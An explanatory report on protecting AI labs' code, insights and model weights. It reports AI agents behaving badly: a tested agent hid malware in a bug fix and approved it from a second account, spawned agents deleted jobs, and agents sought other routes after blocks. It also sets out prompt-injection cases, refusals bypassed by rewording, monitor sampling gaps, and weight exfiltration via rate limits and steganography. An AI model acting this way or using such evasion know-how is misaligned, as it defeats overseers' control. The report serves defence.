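Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that capable attackers can access devices left in hotel rooms, and that a USB cable with a hidden chip costs as little as $180. Travellers can take a spare laptop with little on it and work on a remote machine. They should shut the laptop down instead of letting it sleep, because the key that unlocks an encrypted disk can stay in a sleeping computer's memory.

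An attacker may only need to look at a developer's screen to steal information. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, hired testers obtained sensitive information by looking in 91% of attempts. The experiment's sponsor, 3M, sells screen filters that block this kind of snooping.

RAND's list prohibits using personal devices for work on algorithmic insights at security level 3 and above. In 2022, an intruder got into LastPass through a personal device. A small laboratory that can't buy everyone a laptop can allow email and calendars on personal devices but block those devices from code, the cloud account and the model weights.

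## What changes when coding agents use a developer's access?

A coding agent is an AI program that reads and writes files and runs commands for a developer. A language model, usually on the provider's servers, selects the next action. A program on the developer's computer carries out the action, such as opening a file or running a test, and sends the result back to the model. This repeats until the task is complete.

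A coding agent normally runs under the developer's user account, so it can read any file she can, including key files and saved tokens, and use any tool she has logged in to. In Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI*, a guide to the company's command-line agent, the user asks the agent to create a GitHub repository and upload a project. The agent does this through gh, GitHub's command-line tool, using the user's existing login. The agent needs no password or second factor, and GitHub can't distinguish the request from one the user made herself.

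Agents reach many other services through connectors. MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a common standard for these, and an MCP server is a program that links an agent to a service this way. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers by the security company Astrix, which found that 88% need credentials, 53% rely on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% use OAuth. Developers often leave the fixed keys in settings files. The paper also cites GitGuardian's count of 24,008 secrets in MCP settings files on public GitHub in 2025, 2,117 of them valid.

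### Text that steers the agent

A language model receives the developer's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can mistake one for the other. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into something the agent will read, such as a bug report or a comment in a package's code, and the model follows them as if the developer had written them. The attacker doesn't need malware or stolen credentials, because the agent already has the developer's access.

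In 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed how this works with GitHub's MCP server. An attacker posts an issue (a bug report or request) in a public repository. The developer asks her agent to deal with the open issues. The agent reads the attacker's text, opens her private repositories and publishes their contents in a public pull request (a proposed change to the code). GitHub allows every step because her token covers every repository she can reach.

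Ganesan, an independent researcher, compared this case with four others chosen to illustrate different types of failure, so the comparison doesn't show how common each type is.

| Case | What happened | Underlying weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub MCP server, 2025 | An issue led an agent to publish the contents of private repositories | One token covered all the user's repositories |
| "Comment and Control", 2026 | A pull request's title took over several agents in build pipelines, and they leaked the repository's secrets | The agents could read the secrets, and treated a stranger's text as instructions |
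| Coding-agent exploits, 2025 to 2026 | Branch names leaked tokens, and settings files in a repository bypassed the agent's safety prompts | The safeguards ran inside the agent, where a repository's contents could disable them |
| Nx, August 2025 | Malware stole credentials from developers' machines, partly with the help of their AI tools | Any program on the machine could read the keys and tokens |
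| Shai-Hulud worm, 2025 to 2026 | Malware stole npm and GitHub tokens and spread through the victims' packages | Long-lived publishing tokens worked from any machine |

Ganesan found four classes of failure in these cases:

- The agent, the programs it starts and any malware on the machine can all read the credentials and use them anywhere.
- Safeguards run inside the agent they are meant to restrain.
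- Credentials allow far more than the task needs, for far longer.
- Services can't distinguish an agent's actions from a person's, and nothing ties an action to whoever authorised it.

The Nx and Shai-Hulud attacks used ordinary malware that would have worked on developers who had never used an agent. The other three cases depend on agents.

Models have become harder to trick. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests in which the firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models when a second model was checking their actions. Against Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 42 succeeded with a similar check and 137 with no restrictions. Anthropic paid for the comparison, and OpenAI had released a newer version of its check by the time the results came out. The testers used their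 own software to connect both agents to a browser, so the results leave out protections built into each company's browser tools.

If the attempts were independent, zero successful attacks in 720 attempts would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker who got agents to read 100 hostile texts would have about a 33% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.996^100).

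### The Nx attack and the AI tools on victims' machines

Nx, a tool for building large software projects, is installed about 6 million times a week. The attack on it also began with a pull request's title, but no AI was involved at that stage. Strumpflohner explained in *S1ngularity* that Nx's automation inserted the title into a command without checking it, so the attackers could put their own commands in the title. They used this to steal the project's npm publishing token and published malicious versions of Nx on 26 August 2025.

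An install script in those versions collected tokens and other secrets directly. It then looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q, and ran any it found with permission prompts switched off and instructions to list files that might contain secrets. Finally, it used the victim's gh login to upload the results to a public repository in the victim's account.

The malware's AI search worked badly. GitGuardian (2025) found that it produced the list on only 95 of the 366 systems where the malware tried it. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and a default rule that keeps Gemini inside the project folder blocked almost a quarter of its attempts. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder. Ordinary code stole most of the valid secrets. GitGuardian counted 2,349 secrets in the stolen data, about half of them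 valid, but the roughly 20,000 files that the AI tools helped to steal contained fewer than 100 valid secrets.

Developers can rely more on Gemini's folder limit than on Claude's refusals. The refusals depended on the wording of the request, which the attackers rewrote twice during the attack. The folder limit held even though the malware had switched off the approval prompts.

Two days later, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 6,700 of these repositories, and GitGuardian counted 10,767. Wiz found that nearly 90% of the stolen GitHub tokens were still valid more than a day after GitHub took down the first uploads.

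### Approval fatigue

The simplest defence is for the agent to ask before each risky action, but developers get tired of answering. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as the point when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, though they reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all the prompts turned off.

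In an experiment for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers used the agent on coding tasks, and each saw one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A second model that judged the same commands blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught only six commands that the model missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%.

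The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may be more careful with their own code. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the figures when it made the second model the default. However, OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reported that some users gave the agent unrestricted access to avoid the prompts, and that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything.

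OpenAI also used a second model, but it judges only the actions that would leave the agent's sandbox. In one OpenAI sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The second model approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. The agent found another way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three, and people are more likely to read three prompts than 720.

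A model that reviews another model can make mistakes too. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer blocked 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks that tried to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data, but 90.2% when the test included destructive deletions and data tampering. Some of the misses were minor cases that researchers might also have allowed. The company's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues warned against treating it as a guarantee of security.

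### Sandboxes enforced by the operating system

A sandbox is more reliable if the operating system enforces it, because commands then can't cross the boundary, whatever the model does. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* stresses that a sandbox must restrict access to both files and the network. Without network limits, a tricked agent can send out the developer's SSH keys, and without limits on where it can write, it can change a file that later runs outside the sandbox.

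By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can write only to the project folder, but they can read nearly the whole computer, including the folders that hold SSH keys and Amazon credentials. They also inherit environment variables, where many developers keep API keys. The developer has to block those folders and remove those variables herself. Allowing access to github.com so that the agent can fetch code also gives it somewhere to send stolen data, which is how the Nx malware got its data out.

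Claude Code's sandbox covers the commands the agent runs, but not its built-in tools for reading and editing files. A developer can instead run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine, which is safer if she copies in only the current project. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if Codex runs inside a container with its own sandbox turned off, a malicious project can still steal anything in the container, including Codex's login.

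### What three agents do by default

The table shows the settings that a developer gets in an interactive session on her own computer if she changes nothing.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Antigravity CLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox for commands | Off | On | Off |
| Who reviews risky actions | A second model | The user | The user |
| Network access for commands | Allowed if the second model approves | Off; the agent has to ask | The user approves the command |
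| Files outside the project | Asks before the first read | Asks before editing | No access |

Codex has the strongest defaults, because even if the agent follows a hostile instruction, its commands can't send anything out without the user's approval. Antigravity CLI relies on users to pay attention to approval requests, which they do less carefully as they tire of them. Google also offers a mode that runs commands in a sandbox without asking for approval.

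Claude Code relies mainly on the second model. Anthropic sets this model to block, among other things, sending sensitive data to outside addresses and printing a live credential. By default, it lets the agent read a project's file of secrets, send each credential to the service it belongs to, and push code to the project's main branch. Developers do these things routinely, but these permissions also let a tricked agent change code that colleagues will run. The second model is not given the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, so hostile text in them can't influence it directly.

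A company can impose stricter settings. OpenAI requires staff to run Codex in its sandbox, and the agent needs approval to contact unfamiliar addresses. Administrators can also require Claude Code's sandbox, but developers can still add to the list of commands that run outside it.

### A separate identity for each agent

If an agent uses a developer's token, the code host logs everything the agent does under her name. After a break-in, investigators can't easily tell which actions she took herself, which she told the agent to take and which an attacker told it to take. If the agent has its own account and token, the host logs its actions separately, and the team can cancel its access without locking the developer out.

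The account a coding agent uses should have access only to the repository the agent is working on, and its token should expire when the task ends. The GitHub MCP attack could not have reached the developer's other private repositories if the agent's token had been limited this way. The theft of a token held by LiteLLM's agents in October 2026 was so damaging because it was an owner's token.

A separate account is of little use if the agent can still read the developer's keys, so the agent also needs a sandbox or a container. A separate account also doesn't stop the agent from misusing its legitimate access. An agent allowed to edit one repository can put a backdoor in it, so another person should review the agent's changes.

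Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked detailed permission rules for AI agents as the field's third most important need. One of the paper's authors co-founded a company that sells tools for supervising agents.

### The Agent Authenticator proposal

Ganesan proposes giving agents something like passkeys. An ordinary passkey doesn't suit an agent, because a person has to be there for every login. The proposed system would work as follows:

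1. A separate program, the authenticator, creates a key for one agent and one service. The private key stays in the computer's protected hardware, where neither the model nor malware can copy it.
2. The developer uses her own passkey to sign a mandate, a statement of which services the agent may use, what it may do there, which actions need fresh approval and when the permission ends.
3. When the agent wants to act, the software that runs it reads the service's address from the live connection. The model can't supply a false address, just as a user can't when a browser handles a passkey.
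4. The authenticator checks the request against the mandate. For a high-risk action such as publishing a package, it sends a description to the developer's phone, and her approval is valid for that action only.
5. The service checks the signatures and issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.
6. The authenticator records the action, the agent and the person who signed the mandate. Each record is linked to the one before, so deleting one leaves a detectable gap.

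Nobody has built the full system, so there are no measurements of its security, speed or ease of use. Ganesan instead judged that it would have blocked three of the five cases (Comment and Control, Nx and Shai-Hulud) and limited the damage in the other two.

The verdict on Nx looks too generous because the malware stole the developers' own tokens. A system that protects only agents' credentials would have left those tokens on disk. The system would have blocked the theft only if developers had also moved their own tools to it.

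The proposal also assumes that the attacker doesn't have administrator rights on the computer and hasn't taken over the company's login service. On most desktop systems, the authenticator can't prove which program is asking for a signature, so malware might be able to pose as the agent for actions that need no fresh approval. Prompt injection can still misdirect an agent within the limits of its mandate. Ganesan acknowledges that approval requests may cause the same fatigue as other prompts and that nobody has studied whether people would read them carefully.

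Services would also have to accept the agents' signatures. If a service doesn't, the authenticator could hold an ordinary token and use it for the agent without showing it to the model.

A developer can get some of these benefits with existing tools by running the agent in a container or virtual machine that holds only the project and a short-lived token for its repository, and by letting it contact only the addresses it needs. The agent should not be able to publish releases. A person should approve each release with a security key after checking which version it is.

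## If an account is taken over, what still protects the model weights?

Suppose an attacker has taken over a researcher's account at an AI company and wants to copy the weights of the company's best model, which take up one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes). The login is valid, so the company's servers treat the attacker as the researcher. Whether the attacker gets the weights depends on what the account is allowed to do, which computers it can be used from, whose approval it needs and how fast it can copy data.

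### Approved computers and networks

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists ten notable controls on model weights. Three of them apply as soon as someone tries to use a stolen login. Users can log in to systems that contain weights only from laptops that Anthropic manages and has explicitly approved. Users of cloud accounts with special rights have to log in again every hour. Anthropic's systems reject sensitive operations requested from outside approved networks, even if the credentials are valid.

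These controls stop an attacker who copies a token and tries to use it on their own machine. Malware on the researcher's laptop can get past all three, because the laptop is an approved device on an approved network and the researcher herself logs in again every hour. The attacker can then use her access through the laptop whenever it is on.

### Fewer accounts, for less time

Least privilege means giving each person only the access that their task needs. A company can apply it by letting a person's role determine what they may do, and their project determine which data they may do it to. A researcher who tests how a model answers medical questions has to send it questions, but she doesn't need to read its weight files. An engineer who makes one model run faster may need that model's files, but not those of its successor.

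With access set up this way, most stolen logins don't let an attacker reach the weights. The remaining risk depends heavily on how many accounts can reach them. In Nevo's example, 50 employees have full read access and each has a 2% risk of failing, so the chance that at least one fails is nearly two-thirds. With five such employees, the chance is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%.

Access can also expire. If a researcher has access to the files only when she needs them, for four hours twice a month, an attacker who tries her login at a random moment has about a one in 90 chance of reaching them. But an attacker who can stay on her laptop for weeks can wait until she has access, or request it in her name.

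### Approval by a second person

Two-party approval is meant to stop a request made in someone else's name. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company does this. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the set of protections Anthropic applies to models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons such as biological ones. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key and give a reason. A second person must approve the request when it is made, and the permission ends automatically after a limited time.

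The table shows how likely an attacker is to control enough accounts in a year if each account has a 2% chance of being taken over and any two people on the list can approve each other's requests.

| Accounts on the access list | One account is enough | Two accounts needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 64% | 26% |
| 10 | 18% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.4% |

A second approval helps much more when the list is short. With 50 people on it, there are so many possible pairs that the rule cuts the risk by only about 60%. The figures apply only if accounts are compromised independently. One malicious package could give the attacker several accounts at once, and the second approval would then not stop them.

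### Two credentials are not two people

A system that checks approvals sees only credentials, not who is using them. The attacker who published a malicious LiteLLM release in October 2026 used two engineers' stolen tokens to meet the company's two-engineer rule alone.

An AI agent has used the same trick. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave several models internet access with their usual safeguards off. One agent tried to add malware to an open-source project, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentator's summary. It hid the malware in a genuine bug fix, then approved the change from a second account it controlled.

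A company can tie approvals to people more closely in several ways:

- **Require a fresh touch of a security key for every approval.** Malware that has stolen the approver's session or token can't supply the touch.
- **Show the request on a separate device.** If the approver's laptop is infected, malware could display a harmless request and submit a different one. The approver should see the files, the requester and the end time on, for example, a company phone, and the approval should be valid for that request alone.
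- **Hand out keys in person, and require two people to replace one.** Otherwise an attacker who fools the help desk can register their own key and become the second person.
- **Accept approvals only from named people.** Bots, service accounts and AI agents should not count, and the system should choose the approver so that the requester can't pick someone who never asks questions.
- **Protect the rule itself.** If one administrator can switch off the approval requirement, an attacker needs only that administrator's account.

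The approver still has to consider each request carefully. Claude Code's users approve more than nine in ten permission prompts, and a colleague who gets dozens of requests a day will probably approve nearly all of them too. Someone who gets a few each week can phone the requester when a reason looks odd. A phone call is better evidence than a reply in the company's chat, because the attacker may also control the requester's chat account.

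### Weights on a few servers, behind a narrow interface

A company can let researchers use model weights without letting them download the files. For work that doesn't need the files, RAND recommended interfaces that resist copying, as part of its third security level. With such an interface, the company keeps the weights on a small number of servers. Researchers send questions or tests to a program on those servers, which returns an answer, a score or a chart. The program has no command for returning the weights, so an attacker with a stolen login can't use it to get them. In October 2024, Anthropic said it planned to give researchers tools of this kind. Anthropic also has technical rules against saving weights to storage outside its security perimeter, since an attacker could otherwise copy them to a rented folder at the same cloud provider.

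This kind of interface limits what a thief gets. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described how contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. They could use Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks before an outside tip reached the company in April 2026. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors could send the model questions, but nobody took the weights.

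Some work can't be done through a narrow interface. Researchers who study what happens inside a model need to read its internal numbers, and engineers who compress or speed up a model work on the files directly. If the interface lets researchers run their own code next to the weights, that code may be able to read the weights and send them out a little at a time, disguised as results. The company therefore also has to limit the size of the results. An attacker who breaks into the server itself bypasses the interface.

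The strictest version is an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection. RAND pointed out that this is difficult for commercial models because customers need to reach them online. In May 2026, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had prototyped its main workflows under such conditions, mainly to measure how much productivity it would lose. It now plans to run some models for users in isolated environments soon. It put less work into the corresponding physical security.

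### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

If every other barrier fails, the weights still have to leave the building. Their size helps the defender here, because a company can limit how fast data flows out of the systems that hold them. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 100 megabits per second, a common speed for a home internet connection, copying it takes:

8,000,000,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

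At about 100 megabits per second, copying 1 terabyte of model weights takes about 22 hours, so a theft that begins at six on a Friday evening is over by about four on Saturday afternoon. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 93 days.

Attackers can shorten this in two ways. They can compress the weights by storing each number less precisely. Developers often store weights as 16-bit numbers, and cutting each to 4 bits makes the files four times smaller. The copy works somewhat worse than the original but is usually still useful. Attackers can also split the transfer. If the limit applies to each account or server separately, 100 accounts can send 100 pieces at once. The general formula is:

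time = size in bits / (compression × number of accounts × limit per account)

| Limit per account | One account | One account, compressed four times | 100 accounts | 100 accounts, compressed four times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 2.3 days | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |

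The limit should therefore apply to the total amount of data leaving the protected systems. An attacker then gains nothing by splitting up the transfer, and only compressing the weights helps. Even a strict limit doesn't stop someone from physically carrying out a disk.

A total limit can go only as low as legitimate work allows. If 200 researchers each take out 500 megabytes of charts, logs and results a day, the company needs to let out 100 gigabytes a day, or about 9 megabits per second on average. An attacker who could use all of that allowance would need ten days to take out a terabyte, or two and a half with compression. The attacker would also have to avoid crowding out the researchers, who would notice. A company can lower the limit only after it has found out what its staff send out and why. Anthropic said a benefit of introducing its own limits was that it had to understand how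 data leaves its systems. It called the limits "preliminary" in 2025 and has not published the rates.

### Weights hidden in the model's own answers

The servers that answer customers' questions are harder to protect, because they hold the weights and must send out large amounts of text. An attacker who controls one could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of a model. Each would have to send 100 megabytes, which takes about 13 minutes even at 1 megabit per second.

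One defence can detect data hidden in a language model's answers by recalculating them. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating the probability of each possible token and picking one using a random number. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. If the company fixes the seed, a separate, trusted server can repeat the calculation and should nearly always get the same tokens. An attacker who hides data in the answer has to change some of the tokens, and the check finds tokens that the model would have been very unlikely to pick.

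Uncompromised servers sometimes differ too, because of rounding differences in the hardware, and an attacker can hide a little data within that margin. On a 30-billion-parameter model, Rinberg and colleagues cut the share of the text that could carry hidden data to under 0.5%. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from servers that send out 1,000 gigabytes a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The check also takes less computation than generating the answer did, since a model typically processes existing text three to ten times faster than it generates new text.

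The researchers tested models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading models. The defence also assumes that the attacker hasn't taken over the checking server, and it doesn't cover a model that gives away its own weights as part of its normal behaviour. One of the researchers works at Anthropic, which has since built a prototype that checks whether its live models' answers come from the right weights. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic and found one rare, harmless fault.

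### Logs that someone reads

A slow transfer helps only if someone notices it before it ends. At 1 megabit per second, someone reviewing the logs weekly would catch the theft after at most 8% of the weights had left. At 100 megabits per second, a weekly review would probably come days too late, so the company needs an automatic alarm and someone who can act on it even at the weekend.

Good alarms detect actions that honest staff never take. Anthropic's 2024 plans included decoys such as fake model weights. Staff have no reason to open those files, so any attempt is suspicious, while researchers usually open the real weights for their work.

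Logs also need to cover everyone. The closest public evidence comes from Anthropic's monitoring of the AI agents its staff use, which is separate from its monitoring of weights. According to rud.is, the company checks some kinds of agent activity completely and others at a rate of 0.2% or less, and people review about 50 cases a week. If a monitor checks 0.2% of requests and a theft takes 100 requests, the chance that it sees any of them is about 18% (1 − 0.998^100).

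In one incident, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a highly sensitive cluster. That agent started other agents, which deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic thinks the deletion was a mistake but has no record that could confirm this. By January 2027, the company aims to have central records of all its critical development work and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems.

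### What companies say, and what outsiders have checked

Anthropic said in 2025 that its ASL-3 work had added more than 100 security controls and that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related jobs. Auditors have certified parts of its general security programme, and outside experts reviewed the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. Anthropic has not published those reviews. Its August 2026 risk report again listed the ten main controls on weights, but rud.is noted that the report withheld the caveats on six and did not identify which six. Withholding them is defensible because a list of weak points would help attackers, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge how well the controls work. In 2025 Anthropic said it still had work to do to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its controls.

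Outsiders have tested some related systems. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Cathedral's agents broke into Anthropic's business systems in October 2026. Anthropic says they did not reach the weights, and neither company has said whether the agents tried to.

In a June 2024 post about its research infrastructure, OpenAI said that staff need approval from more than one person to access storage containing model weights, and that this access expires unless they renew it. The research network allows outgoing connections only to a list of approved internet addresses. This prevents a thief from sending files to their own server, but they could still send them to an approved site that accepts uploads. The post is OpenAI's own description, and the design may have changed since.

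Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, matches dangerous abilities in a model to increasing levels of protection for its weights. In the first version, one level would prevent anyone outside a core research team from accessing the raw weights on their own authority. The framework describes what Google DeepMind intends to do as its models improve, but gives little information about which controls are already working. Anthropic has called the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks "broadly similar" to its own, but this refers to their general approach, not to how well each company protects its weights.

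Anthropic says its protections are designed to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not states that specifically target the company. According to rud.is, Anthropic added in August 2026 that no leading AI developer meets the higher standard of stopping such states.

### People who already have access

Login security does not stop an employee with legitimate access from stealing model weights. Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats ASL-3 is meant to protect against. The term covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Until May 2025, Anthropic excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

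That exclusion is hard to separate from the stolen login at the start of this section, because a criminal who controls such an employee's laptop can do almost everything the employee can, and Anthropic does aim to stop that criminal. Two-party approval helps against both, since an honest colleague may refuse a request from either the employee or the criminal.

The best-documented insider theft at an AI developer involved documents. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer for training models. During the months he was uploading them,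 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he then founded his own company in China. He told investors he could copy and adapt Google's designs to produce an AI supercomputer. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

According to prosecutors' original indictment, he avoided immediate detection by copying text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors also said an intern used his Google badge several times while he was in China so that he would seem to be in the office.

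In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison, above the recommended range of zero to six months. The sentence also includes two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer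 Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

An outgoing-data limit would not have stopped Ding. At 100 kilobytes a page, 2,000 pages would come to 200 megabytes, which could be sent in 27 minutes under a limit of 1 megabit per second. Two-party approval would be too slow for documents that engineers consult all day. Narrower access might have helped. Ding's lawyers argued that large numbers of Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury did not accept this as a defence, but if it was true, Google could have given him access to fewer documents.

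A company can also block personal cloud accounts on work laptops and set alarms for both single large uploads and small uploads that continue for months. Checking an employee's activity after they resign is worth doing, but it would have come late in this case because Ding had finished uploading the files about eight months before he left.

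## Which controls are recommended or required, and at what cost?

Short access lists, second approvals and limits on outgoing data all slow research, and a company that publishes its weights needs almost none of them. The right level of protection depends on who is likely to attack and how hard they will try. RAND's scale sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into one operation, and for each class it describes a system that could probably keep them out.

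### RAND's five levels

The first scale, from 2024, covers model weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, security companies and AI companies, and listed 38 routes for stealing weights, from cracking a password to an armed break-in. The experts scored each route's feasibility for each class of attacker from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The scale includes a defence against a route starting at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight routes are probably feasible only for the two strongest classes, so a company concerned about criminals but not governments can defend against those later.

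In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights, using input from 20 experts and a list of 44 routes. Six routes are specific to insights, and several of these need no hacking, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder or getting staff to reveal details in conversation. The table combines the two scales.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Main controls that enter at this level |
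| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | MFA, usually with text-message or app codes; single sign-on; least privilege |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Security keys for access to weights; weights only on servers; device management; a list of approved browser extensions; informal limits on who hears about sensitive research |
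| 3 | Criminal gangs, corporate spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Two-party approval; interfaces that resist copying; formal compartments; no personal devices |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading states | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data; encryption between compartments; rules on travel and social media |
| 5 | The top priorities of the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Weights on isolated networks, except in products; no remote work on protected insights |

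A compartment is a group of people and files that a company separates from the rest, so that one dishonest or hacked employee can't reveal everything. At level 2, teams simply limit sensitive work to people who need it. At level 3, each compartment has a name, an access list and its own confidentiality agreement, and the company's login system enforces the boundary. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

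A company can choose different security levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an organisation that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks attackers want the weights more.

RAND's 2024 scale is out of date on logins. It accepts text-message and app codes at level 1, but criminals with little skill can now rent kits that relay those codes, so even a lone developer has reason to start with the level 2 method. Level 2 also calls for touching the key again before any sensitive action taken more than about a minute after the last touch. Few companies are likely to apply that to ordinary work, but it would hinder malware that waits for a developer to log in.

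RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework descriptive because it estimates what a company would need to protect a given insight from a given attacker, and the company chooses the insight and the attacker. A company that says it has reached level 3 is therefore reporting its own judgement. RAND considers it difficult, and even controversial, to decide whether a real system meets a level.

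### Advice from governments

The closest thing to official advice on model weights is *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the National Security Agency wrote with six other agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agencies recommend phishing-resistant MFA for access to information and services, separate computers for administrators, and two-person control over access to weights. They do not tie two-person control to any class of attacker, whereas RAND does not ask for two-party approval until level 3.

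The agencies' advice is for organisations that run AI systems built by others, either on their own premises or in a private cloud, rather than for companies that build models. NSA (2024) named the owners of national security systems and defence contractors as the intended readers in its announcement. Developers can still use most of the advice. The recommendation to inspect models in a separate, secure environment before running them on the main network matters to anyone who downloads models.

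In a 2022 fact sheet, CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, urges every organisation to adopt phishing-resistant MFA, using security keys, passkeys or smart cards. It recommends number matching only as a stopgap and text messages only as a last resort. A White House memorandum from the same year requires federal agencies to use phishing-resistant MFA for their own staff, but companies are only advised to use it.

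NIST SP 800-218A (July 2024) extends NIST's general guideline on secure software development to AI. The general guideline already covers MFA and hardened computers for developers. The AI supplement adds least-privilege access to model weights, continuous monitoring of them, and further measures in proportion to the risk, such as two-party approval and air-gapped environments. It sets no threshold at which a company should adopt those stronger measures, so two companies could follow it and end up with very different protection.

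### What the law requires

The EU has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure, but does not define "adequate". A Code of Practice gives the details. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts, for showing compliance with the Act.

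The Code's security measures resemble RAND's lower levels. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists MFA, strong identity and access controls, and restrictions on sharing devices and accounts. For unreleased models, signatories also keep a register of every place where they store weights, and let only authorised people and software access the weights. They choose which attackers to defend against, but must include both insiders and non-state outsiders. A signatory may skip these measures for any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

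The Code applies to few companies. Its drafters wrote, in a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had assumed about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the Act's threshold, a training run of 10^25 calculations, could soon cover hundreds of models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the Code, but Meta refused. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code may influence the minimum standard people expect of leading AI developers elsewhere.

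The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). Enforcement has therefore been possible for only four months, and only for models released since the duties began. In June 2026 the EU postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes this delay and finds that the Act contains relatively little on the misuse of AI agents, while the voluntary Code demands much more on misuse and cybersecurity.

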